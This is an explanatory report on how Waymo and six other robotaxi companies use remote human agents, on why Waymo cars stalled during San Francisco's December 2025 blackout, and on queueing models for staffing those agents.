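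Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is therefore not important for understanding how well the system performs. It says the rate per mile has fallen over time, but it treats the rate itself as a trade secret. The number would still be useful to outsiders, because even requests that the car later resolves are evidence of how readily it asks, and a fleet that asks readily depends more on quick answers.

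After the blackout, Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". During a known power cut, a signal that looks dark is less likely to be a red light hidden by glare, so the car's estimate of *p* should fall. Waymo did not say in the announcement whether the cars will also take into account how long an answer is likely to take.

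## How is a request handled once the car has sent it?

When a Waymo car sends a request, the company's software looks for an available agent who is certified for that type of question. Agents wait in what Waymo calls a "work assignment pool", take one request, answer it and return to the pool. Because they are not assigned their own groups of cars, different people may answer two requests from the same trip, possibly from different countries. Waymo explained this in its letter to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026, which is far more detailed than the description of fleet response it published in 2024.

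### What the agent has to answer

The easiest requests have little to do with driving. An agent may only have to check whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean. A count of all requests would therefore overstate how often the driving software needs help, although Waymo could avoid this by counting driving questions separately.

Agents and cars communicate mainly through questions and answers, according to Waymo. The school-bus prompt in Austin called for a yes or no. The check at a dark signal probably does too, since the agent only has to verify that the car may go. When the car asks which lane a row of cones closes, the agent has to pick a lane. A yes-or-no question is quick to answer and easy for software to use, but a yes or no can't convey an instruction such as "the signal is dead, but wait for the police officer on the left". It is unclear whether an agent's screen offers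 any way to add one.

In other situations the car needs a route. Waymo gives the example of a blocked, narrow street where its car was in the way of a truck. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across private driveways, but an agent's guidance helped this one make more room. Waymo's letter to Markey describes what appears to be the same video. The car waited to take the suggested route because it had spotted a cyclist about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to create space, and the agent then proposed that it rejoin the road, which it did. A situation like this can take several exchanges and occupy an agent for much longer than a yes-or-no question.

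Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car, because emergency braking and swerving have to happen faster than a person could read a question.

### What the car does while it waits

In Waymo's general account, the car keeps driving while its request is open and may end up not needing the answer. This makes sense for a car that asks early about cones ahead.

In its January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo wrote that its cars at dark signals "wait until their requests are addressed" by agents, which it said usually happens promptly. The company presents the wait as a precaution against a car entering a junction when it should not. But waiting also makes the car depend on the agent in a way that the general account does not suggest. Waymo has not given a time limit after which the car would stop waiting and either cross or pull over.

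Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who has worked on the J3016 definitions, wrote earlier in 2025 that he did not know what Waymo's system does while it awaits remote assistance. He repeated this after the blackout in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, where he argued for a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition.

The companies say more about what happens when the connection fails. A Waymo car that loses contact with its agents can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Nuro's cars also go to a "safe state". These fallbacks do not obviously apply when the connection works but every agent is busy, which Waymo says happened in San Francisco.

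When a Waymo car detects a possible collision, an alert should reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds so that a person can confirm what happened. The car is designed to pull over with or without that confirmation. Pulling over is nearly always right after a crash, but there is no equally safe default at a dark junction.

### Whether the car may reject the answer

Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that with every software release it checks that its cars can still reject an agent's suggestion. All seven companies that replied to the senator gave similar assurances, according to his office. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, says its software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Its system also blocks expired commands, which should prevent a car from acting on an answer that arrives too late.

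The case of the cyclist on the narrow street is a good example of how rejection should work. The software could reject the agent's suggested path just by detecting that it would soon be occupied, whatever the agent's reason for suggesting it.

A wrong answer to a factual question is harder to reject. If the car asks whether a bus has its signals on and the agent says no, the software can overrule the agent only if it already has good evidence that the signals are on. A car that asked because it was unsure may not have that evidence. In Austin, the car acted on the wrong answer. During a confirmation check at a dark signal, the car can refuse to pull out in front of a van it has detected. But if the agent mistakes a red light hidden by glare for a dead one, the sensors may show nothing wrong until cross traffic appears.

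Markey also asked what proportion of sessions end with a human changing the car's driving plan. Waymo withheld the figure as a trade secret. Without that figure or a count of rejected suggestions, outsiders cannot judge how much the car depends on Waymo's agents in practice.

### Who takes the harder cases

Waymo gives its most difficult cases to its Event Response Team, whose members are its most experienced agents and all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. Other agents can get help from a supervisor, and must escalate a case if the connection becomes very slow.

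Members of the Event Response Team have one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey in February that nobody had ever used the tool outside training. An ordinary agent's answer can also cause a stopped car to move, though in that case the car does the driving. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) could therefore mislead when it reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle.

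Waymo has a separate group of incident managers for problems that affect a whole city. They are on duty around the clock and can call on more than 100 specialists within the company. They coordinate the company's response and do not answer requests from individual cars. If one remote assistance centre fails, the system sends its requests to another.

### How many agents there are

Waymo's letter makes clear that the figure of about 70 agents for about 3,000 cars in February 2026 counts only those on duty at one moment. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported this correctly, but other outlets wrote as if the 70 were the whole team. The Voice of San Francisco wrote that Waymo maintains "a cadre of about 70 remote assistants", and Futurism, a technology news site, referred to "the 70 remote assistance agents".

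The number of people employed must be several times higher than the number on duty. Waymo's example shifts run from 5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am. If 70 people work each of these shifts every day, Waymo has to fill 1,470 shifts a week. At five shifts per person, that takes 294 agents, before allowing for holidays, illness and retraining. Waymo has not published the real figure, and the estimate would change if many agents worked part-time.

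Dividing 3,000 cars by 70 agents gives about 43 cars for each agent on duty, but agents see a car only when it asks for help. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, whose members may be busy with a collision or a police call, and some of the 3,000 cars are always parked or charging. Calculating spare capacity would require the number of agents free to answer and the number of cars on the road. Waymo treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, and its representatives declined to give it to San Francisco's supervisors in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

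Waymo uses forecasts to decide how many agents it needs. It bases them on past requests, tracked by city and time of day, and on projected trips and mileage. This should work well for a busy Saturday night, but a forecast based on ordinary days will not predict a power failure. Waymo says it can deploy additional agents when needed, but does not say how quickly.

The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half are in each country.

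### Licences, training and supervision

Every Waymo agent must have a driving licence, but agents in the Philippines need only a Philippine one. They must also speak English at level B2 (upper intermediate) on the European scale. Applicants must have at least five years without violations on their driving record and pass criminal background checks, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition.

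New agents attend lectures on how the automated driving system works, watch experienced colleagues, and practise on simulations that replay real events. They then use the live tools under supervision. Agents must pass a test for each type of request before answering it for real, and the software locks any tools they are not certified to use. All agents must recertify every six months. Waymo does not state how long the initial training lasts, whereas Motional says its own takes about 60 days.

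Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time. These may conflict, since an agent might take extra time to rewind the video and check a dark junction again. The company says an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must complete remedial training, though this presumably applies only to mistakes that someone notices. Supervisors hold monthly coaching sessions with agents. They also review a sample of each agent's work, and the system logs every interaction, so Waymo should be able to find errors that had no visible consequence.

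Working hours vary between companies. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours and must take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's example shifts last nine hours, but its agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system then passes their requests to someone else. During a surge of requests, each agent who logs out would lengthen the queue for those still working.

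### How the seven companies compare

The table combines information from the seven companies' letters with further figures that some of them gave to Markey's staff. The delays cover one-way transmission between car and agent and do not include the time the agent needs to think.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Stated qualifications | Stated one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
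| Aurora | Give information or advice; no remote driving | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US licence, five years' driving history, clean record | None given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices; no remote driving | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US licence, experience of remote operations | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path; no remote driving | Las Vegas | US licence, with a few exceptions for physical disability | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
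| Nuro | Give limited, structured input; no remote driving | United States | US licence, clean record, regular drug tests | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, send short commands; drive directly as a last resort | Austin; Palo Alto, California | US licence held for three years, clean record | None given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path; 2 mph tool for a few US staff, unused outside training as of February 2026 | Arizona; Michigan; the Philippines | US or Philippine licence, five clean years | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
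| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path; no remote driving | Several US centres | Driving licence, record and background checks | 333 ms at worst |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the companies, because Waymo gives a median and Zoox gives a worst case. Zoox's typical delay may well be shorter than Waymo's. Motional's two figures probably differ because the car sends video to the agent and gets back short instructions, which contain much less data.

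Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance. A remote driver who sees a child 300 milliseconds late also brakes 300 milliseconds late, whereas an agent's confirmation that a signal has no power stays accurate for longer than that.

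Zoox monitors how busy its agents are. When requests outnumber staff, it can bring in more agents, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of cars available to passengers. None of the other six describes such a direct link between agents' workload and the number of cars in service.

### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla is the only one of the seven that permits its remote staff to drive a car directly. Press reports of this are correct, but Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026 lists several conditions. Staff may take control only after trying every other available intervention. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less, and its automated system must grant access. The system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before accepting commands, and it limits the speed to 10 mph.

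Tesla writes in one place that staff can take over at up to 2 mph, but in another that direct input may begin only when the car is stationary. The practical difference is small, but a regulator would want to know which rule the software enforces.

Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. A car stuck across a junction would be one example. The risk depends on speed and delay. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 27 centimetres at 2 mph. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is, although the delay matters more for Tesla than for the other companies.

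Short of driving a car, Tesla's staff can nudge it forwards or backwards at low speed, lock or unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination. As at Waymo, software assigns each request to a staff member, and staff cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

Waymo says that none of its staff can start driving a car remotely. Its 2 mph tool makes this less clear-cut, since a person decides that the car should move and the steering is fixed. Waymo would reply that the agent only prompts the movement and the automated system carries it out. Waymo does not say whether the car can refuse or interrupt that movement, which would help settle the question. Tesla's staff have much wider powers, because they can take direct control of the car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

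### The objection to agents abroad

Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote agents outside the United States. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed this at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Markey called this a safety issue because information might arrive late, the agents might not know American roads, and the arrangement might be easier to hack. He also criticised companies for automating driving jobs while relying on lower-paid workers abroad.

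Tesla, a competitor, similarly argued in a filing quoted by TechSpot that domestic staff know local road rules better, have better network connections and are less exposed to cyberattacks.

Waymo says the route through the network affects delay much more than physical distance does. Its centres in Arizona and Michigan are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office responds that the delay from the Philippines is still two-thirds longer. Both sets of figures are correct, but the extra delay is 100 milliseconds each way, or a fifth of a second for the round trip, which is very little when an answer takes several seconds.

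The question came up again on 2 March 2026, when San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. One of them, Bilal Mahmood, asked Waymo how it could justify relying on operators in the Philippines to assess an emergency in the city. On Waymo's published figures, distance can't have caused the long waits, because a delay of a fifth of a second is trivial beside a stop of two minutes or more. Waymo blames the number of requests, and a shortage of free agents would have the same effect wherever they sat. The delay figures don't show whether agents in one country answered more slowly or made more mistakes that evening.

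I find the objection about road knowledge more serious, though a US licence is an imperfect remedy. An agent with a Michigan licence has never had to pass a test on California's rule for dark T-junctions. Waymo trains its overseas agents on local road rules, and good training may be worth more than a licence from another state. But a public authority has tested a licensed driver, whereas outsiders have to rely on Waymo's account of what its own tests cover, apart from the 2025 audit.

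To guard against hacking, Waymo encrypts the connection, restricts agents to company devices and bans personal electronics from the operations floor. Markey's office objects that foreign laws may apply to the overseas centres, which encryption does not address. Waymo also supervises its overseas agents partly through outside contractors, so another organisation has to follow the rules.

Besides cost, the time difference is a practical reason for the arrangement. In winter the Philippines is 16 hours ahead of California, so the shift from 9 pm to 6 am in San Francisco runs from 1 pm to 10 pm there, when people are generally more alert than in the middle of the night.

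### Changes since the letters

By the March hearing, Waymo had carried out its plan to tell its cars about regional power cuts. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said that in such an outage, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the agent's second opinion in the situation that had produced the surge, so it is safe only if the cars recognise dead signals as well as Waymo believes.

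Waymo also told the supervisors that it had introduced a triage system for operational problems and had given more training to the staff who answer its emergency hotline. At the end of the hearing, Mahmood said he hoped Waymo would keep its commitments to expand staffing. The company would not say when its capacity would increase.

The February staffing figures predate Waymo's expansion from six cities to the 15 that The Star counted in August. If Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty for its fleet, now nearly 4,000, there would be about 57 cars per agent instead of 43. Waymo expected requests per mile to keep falling, so it may not need to hire in proportion to the fleet, but agents now have to learn the road rules of more cities.

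## Why did driverless cars stop in the San Francisco blackout?

Waymo says its cars stopped mainly because they sent confirmation requests faster than its agents could answer them. The surge in requests began at about 5 pm on 20 December 2025, but some signals had been dark since at least noon. An explanation therefore has to show why the cars stopped in the evening and why, by Waymo's account, they had little trouble in the five hours before.

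### From the first outages to 5 pm

The city lost power in stages. The first outage came at around 9:40 am in two western neighbourhoods, according to SFist's *Power restored for all but 20,000 PG&E customers in SF* (2025), and it reached Market Street by about 10 am. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an engineering investigation for the utility company PG&E, reports that the substation fire started at about 1:04 pm, most likely because an insulating board failed.

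PG&E then shut down the substation so that firefighters could work safely. This cut off more customers, according to *How experience and skill guided 1245 members through the SF Mission substation* (2026), an account by the electricity workers' union IBEW 1245. The outage peaked at about 4 pm, when roughly 130,000 homes and businesses had no power, according to KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco* (2025).

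Waymo says in its January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that it detected the first dark signals at about noon and that its cars had no "notable issues" with them during the initial hours. At about 3 pm the company began calling some cars back to its depots, but only because its own buildings had lost power. An hour later it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city, according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), Mass Transit's reprint of the Chronicle's story.

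The city's records show some trouble before 5 pm. The first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reported that ten minutes later someone called 311, the city's non-emergency line, about a Waymo stopped at a dark signal on Geary Boulevard. Two incidents among hundreds of cars do not disprove Waymo's claim that the fleet was coping. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the city's supervisors that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

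### The evening surge and the suspension

At about 5 pm, the cars sent far more confirmation requests than usual. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how long the cars waited.

The reason the surge came at 5 pm is unclear. Waymo points to the scale and persistence of the outage, but other conditions had changed too. PG&E's shutdown had darkened more of the city about an hour earlier. The sun set just before 5 pm, and street lights were presumably out in many of the same places. It was also raining heavily at some point, according to a driver who told the commission he had been stuck behind a stationary Waymo. The delays may then have caused more delays, because a car that waits at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, including other Waymo cars, and makes the junction harder for the next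 car to read. These causes are plausible, but confirming them would require examining the requests themselves.

Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, but the city received most of its reports about the cars between 6 and 8 pm, according to SFMTA, its transport agency. Part of the reason must be that a suspension stops new trips but does not take cars off the street. Some still had passengers, and any car returning to a depot might have to cross more dark junctions and ask for confirmation again. A video from that evening showed Waymo cars jammed outside the company's depot at 14th and Folsom streets. Waymo says it told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back in waves.

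The public heard about the suspension over an hour later. Mission Local (2025) received the company's statement a little after 7 pm. At 8:24 pm, Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, texted Mayor Daniel Lurie that "all locations are clear", apparently meaning the places he had reported to her. She added that Waymo's teams were still finding new locations. People kept complaining to 311 until just after 10 pm.

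Service resumed on Sunday, except in areas that still had no power. Mission Local reported that the cars were back on the road that afternoon, but Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell say the announcement came at 7 pm. PG&E (2025) says it reconnected the last 3,800 customers at 4:31 am on Tuesday 23 December.

### What the figures count

The published figures count different things, and news reports have often confused them.

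| What the figure counts | Number | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars that drove in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | 829 | Waymo |
| Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed on Saturday | More than 7,000 | Waymo |
| Stoppage events in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Separate incidents that people reported to the city with a location, 2 pm to midnight | 42 | SFMTA |
| Calls from city dispatchers to Waymo's first responder line, about 3 to 8 pm | 31 | SFMTA |

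A stoppage event is one stop of at least two minutes by one car, so a car that stopped three times counts as three events. Waymo had 829 cars in the area, so the average is about 1.9 stops per car, though some cars may have had none. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly counted the stops as "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, made the same mistake.

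The measure also doesn't show how long a stop lasted beyond two minutes, so a car that blocked a lane for an hour counts the same as one that stopped for two minutes. Shorter stops aren't counted. At two minutes each, the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours, and the true total could be far higher. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

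Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of these cars may still have had help, because a car that crosses after receiving an agent's confirmation also drives itself. A successful crossing could also follow a long wait. A car that stood at a dark signal for ten minutes and then crossed safely would presumably be counted in both the 7,000 crossings and the 1,593 stops.

Waymo has not published the number of long stops at dark signals, so the rate of such stops can't be calculated. Dividing all the long stops by the number of dark signals crossed gives more than one stop for every five signals, but Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that one car could stop more than once on the way to the same junction. The two counts also cover slightly different periods.

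Stopped cars that did not drive on had to be retrieved. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 cases in which its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved a car, while SFCTA reports at least 63. Waymo's percentage is consistent with either number. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way of traffic, so these figures don't show how many lanes were blocked.

Waymo and SFMTA disagree more about how many cars police and firefighters had to move. Waymo knows of two cases. SFMTA found at least four incidents in the city's records and thinks the true number is much higher, because crews in an emergency have more urgent work than reporting each car they move. Waymo should have a record of each time someone switched a car to manual driving, while the city would also know of cars that its staff moved by other means. Comparing the two sets of records would probably resolve most of the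 difference.

At a conference on 9 January 2026, the commission's judge asked whether even the number of stops alone was confidential, and Waymo's lawyer said it was. According to the transcript, CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), he argued that anyone who combined the number with a map of the dark signals could work out how intensively Waymo used its fleet. Waymo voluntarily published the number three weeks later, but it has not given up its general claim that such data is confidential.

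### The effect on the city

The emergency services were already busy. Dispatchers received 3,978 911 calls that day, about 40% more than average, and the fire department's calls over 24 hours rose by 58%. The large majority of the 911 calls were unrelated to driverless cars, but dispatchers also spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone to Waymo, mostly on hold. One of their 31 calls to the company lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes.

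Besides the car at the substation, the fire department recorded two cases in which a Waymo obstructed an emergency crew. In one, dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma and 7th streets at 5:14 pm, and a stationary Waymo blocked its way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not say what happened to the patient.

The other case was a fire in Chinatown. The city warned driverless-car companies to avoid the area at 5:32 pm and again at 5:37. The first fire engine got through, but a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue stopped another unit. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Lurie texted Mawakana about the car, the first of five messages he sent over three hours. Carroll later said the mayor reached Waymo's leadership "pretty immediately", but few emergency crews can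 rely on a mayor's help.

In seven of the 42 reported incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's public transport service, and one Muni vehicle lost 41 minutes. The transport agency says this is also an undercount, because its controllers heard of further cases by radio or phone that nobody wrote down. One 311 caller complained of waiting almost 15 minutes to cross a junction because a Waymo was blocking the bus.

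On the previous Saturday, the city had identified only six incidents involving driverless cars. The sevenfold increase is good evidence that the cars caused far more trouble than usual, but it doesn't measure how much they added to the city's delays. SFMTA says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

### Waymo's explanation and apology

At the supervisors' hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain gave much the same explanation as the January filing, blaming the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach" to fully dark signals. Waymo also found that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and decided to withdraw the fleet.

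Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, apologised for the company's communication with the city. He said Waymo "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps" and called its delay in contacting the city "unacceptable". The surge also slowed Waymo's first responder line, according to SFCTA's summary of the hearing. This may be because the Event Response Team, which takes the hardest requests from cars, also talks to the police.

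Cooper said Waymo did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations safely. That is a good reason not to cancel trips that had already begun, since doing so would have left people on dark, wet streets. But it does not explain why Waymo kept accepting new passengers for almost an hour after the surge started.

PG&E's estimates better explain that delay. If Waymo expected the power back within the hour, continuing the service would have seemed reasonable. It is less clear why the company relied on the estimates for so long when it knew from 3 pm that its own depots had no power.

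The mayor may also have influenced the decision. Lurie told reporters that he had phoned Mawakana and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately" and that Waymo had complied. His first text, at 5:46 pm, came nine minutes before the suspension. But the published messages do not show when the phone call happened, and at 8:24 pm he was still asking whether the cars were completely off the roads. This suggests he had not known about the suspension at the time.

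### Other explanations for the stops

#### Lost mobile coverage

The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes the danger of driverless cars losing contact with their remote staff. Agents need video from the car's cameras, so a poor connection can delay an answer even when an agent is free.

Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its blog post a day later and its explanation to the commission in January, Waymo blamed the number of requests and did not mention connectivity.

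Poor coverage was probably not the main cause. The requests that overwhelmed the agents reached them, so many cars must have had a working connection. A Waymo car that loses contact is also supposed to drive on until it can pull over, rather than wait at the junction for an answer. But a connection can be too slow for video without failing completely. If mobile masts were running on backup batteries, some may have run out during the evening, which would fit the timing of the surge. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how much of each delay came from the connection and how much from waiting for an agent.

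#### Gridlock

Waymo argues that the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals were the main causes of the gridlock, and that its own delays only contributed. This is plausible for the city as a whole, since 829 cars are a small part of its traffic. Congestion can also explain some of the stops, because a car may stand still for two minutes when the far side of the junction is full, whether or not it has asked for help.

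But gridlock does not explain some of the videos from that evening. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross, and others that stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing drivers to swerve around them. If other drivers could get past a Waymo, traffic was not blocking it.

Waymo's public explanation also does not cover the cars that stopped in the middle of junctions. A car that requests confirmation before crossing a dark junction should do so at the stop line and wait there. The cars that stopped halfway may have encountered pedestrians or erratic drivers and sent a second request, or their software may have abandoned the crossing for some other reason.

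#### A failure of design or planning

The cars had the right rule for dark signals, but in some cases they waited for an agent's answer before acting on it. The 7,000 crossings are strong evidence against the general explanation that the cars lacked a rule, even if agents helped with some of them.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and said the jams could have been resolved if the cars had operated without the confirmation checks. He is probably right about the jams, but removing the checks might also have led to more collisions. The checks exist to catch errors, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many wrong moves the human agents prevented that evening.

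Waymo had considered power cuts, since its checks had worked in smaller ones, but it apparently had not prepared for a blackout in which hundreds of cars might need an answer at the same time. "Somehow, they didn't consider this case of massive power failure," Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, told the Standard. Handling so many requests is largely a queueing problem, because even a modest shortage of agents produces long waits if it persists.

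Waymo's account is therefore a credible explanation for many of the stops, with poor coverage and heavy traffic as likely additional causes. It is less flattering to Waymo than it may sound, because the company chose to make the cars wait, decided how many agents would be on duty, and kept the service running while the queue grew.

### How Tesla's and Zoox's cars fared

Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so their performance in the blackout doesn't show whether driverless cars could have avoided stopping. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted that "Tesla Robotaxis were unaffected by the SF power outage", and Tesla's representative confirmed to the commission that its rides had continued without interruption. But these were Level 2 cars, in which the driver must supervise the system at all times. Each driver could judge a dark junction on the spot, so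 no car had to wait in a queue for an answer.

Zoox would be a much better comparison, because its cars have no driver. It was running a limited, invitation-only service in the city at the time, according to Smart Cities Dive. Zoox did not answer the Standard's questions about the blackout. When the commission's judge asked in January whether the outage had affected its cars, its lawyer asked for more time and said the company would prefer to reply in writing. Zoox later filed written comments. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, cites them on the unrelated subject of vehicle exemptions. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence for Zoox's design, because a small fleet sends few requests and is much less likely to overwhelm its agents.

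### What Waymo changed

The main change is the outage update, which lets cars cross dark signals without asking an agent when Waymo has marked the region as having a blackout. Waymo told the commission at the end of January that the update was in place. The update directly addresses the cause Waymo identified by reducing the number of requests rather than adding people to answer them.

The update depends on an accurate map of the outage. On 20 December the affected area grew from a few neighbourhoods in the morning to nearly a third of the city by late afternoon. By 9:30 pm crews had restored power to about 70% of customers, according to IBEW 1245. If Waymo had marked the whole area at 4 pm and not revised it, the map that evening would have shown dead signals at many junctions where the lights were working again. A car that failed to detect a red light there because of glare or rain would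 have been more likely to treat the signal as dead. Waymo has not explained how it draws the boundary or how quickly it removes areas where power has returned.

The new internal alerts about sudden increases in requests should warn the company earlier. On 20 December, such an alert might have gone off at around 5 pm, but how much it helped would have depended on how quickly someone acted on it. Waymo says it has also revised how its operations team responds to power cuts.

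Waymo has given fewer details about staffing. Cooper told the supervisors that the company had improved its ability to bring in more people during major incidents, but he could not say how many it had added. Jain pointed to Waymo's existing system for matching agents to demand, but that system had not supplied enough agents in December. Another idea raised at the hearing was paying workers from companies such as DoorDash, the food delivery firm, to help with stalled cars. This could speed up retrievals, but it would not help cars that are only waiting for an agent's answer.

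The city also wanted Waymo to feed the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its cars' software, but Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. Of all the proposals, this one has the clearest connection to the Chinatown fire, where the city sent two warnings and a Waymo still blocked the street. It might not have freed a car already stuck there, but it could have kept others away. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the 53-minute call with a state law that, from July 2026, requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

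Only another large outage can properly test these changes. SFMTA mentions further stops in the days after 20 December, while parts of the city still had no power, but Waymo was only beginning to roll out the update then. The blackout was one of six PG&E outages over the holidays, according to KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis*, so more data may come soon. The most useful figures would be the number of requests per dark signal, the time cars spent waiting for an answer, and any collisions or wrong moves at junctions they crossed without requesting confirmation.

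## How many people does it take to answer the requests?

On an ordinary day, a company needs far fewer agents than cars because few cars ask for help at the same moment. If each car asks once an hour and each answer takes a minute, one agent can handle dozens of cars. A remote driver, by contrast, can drive only one vehicle at a time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated 250 remotely driven trucks and found that losses rose steeply with fewer than 0.6 operators per truck. Waymo's roughly 70 agents for 3,000 cars amount to about 0.02 per car.

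Waymo doesn't disclose its rate of requests, but the size of its team roughly limits how high the rate can be. In February 2026 its cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each answer takes one minute, 70 agents working without pause could give 4,200 answers an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles driven. Agents also need some idle time, or the queue becomes long even on a quiet day.

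### The standard waiting-line model

Call centres often use the Erlang C formula, which comes from the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges, to work out how many staff they need. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses it to work out how many people are needed to help driverless vehicles remotely.

The *arrival rate* is the average number of requests per hour, and the *service time* is the average time an agent spends on each one. Multiplying the two gives *A*, the average number of agents the work keeps busy. *Utilisation* is *A* divided by *N*, the number of agents on duty. The chance that a new request has to wait is

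*P* = *X* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

The terms 1, *A*, *A*²/2! and so on are the relative chances that no agent is busy, that one is, that two are, and so on. *X* is the relative chance that all of them are busy. The mean wait over all requests is *P* times the service time, divided by *N* − *A*. The formula works only if *A* is smaller than *N*, because otherwise the queue keeps growing.

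Take an invented team of 20 agents who need one minute per request on average.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Share that wait | Mean wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.02 seconds |
| 1,080 | 90% | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 1,140 | 95% | 76% | 45 seconds |
| 1,800 | 150% | Soon all of them | Keeps growing; about 30 minutes for a request made after one hour |

From the first row to the third, the workload less than doubles, but the mean wait becomes about 2,000 times as long. At 600 requests an hour, ten agents are free on average, so a few extra requests can usually be answered right away. At 1,140, only one is free on average, so even a small cluster of requests forms a queue that takes a long time to clear.

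At 1,800 requests an hour, the team of 20 agents can answer only 1,200, so the backlog grows by 600 an hour. A car that asks after one hour has about 600 cars ahead of it and waits about half an hour. If requests then fall back to 600 an hour, the team needs another hour to clear the backlog, or ten hours if they fall only to 1,140.

Slower answers have the same effect as more requests. If a dark, wet junction takes an agent two minutes to assess instead of one, 600 requests an hour fill the whole team's time.

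Large teams cope better than small ones at the same utilisation. With two agents who are busy half the time, a third of requests have to wait, compared with 0.4% for the team of 20. This favours a single pool of agents, like Waymo's, over a separate team for each city. But a surge in requests from San Francisco could then lengthen the wait for a car in Phoenix.

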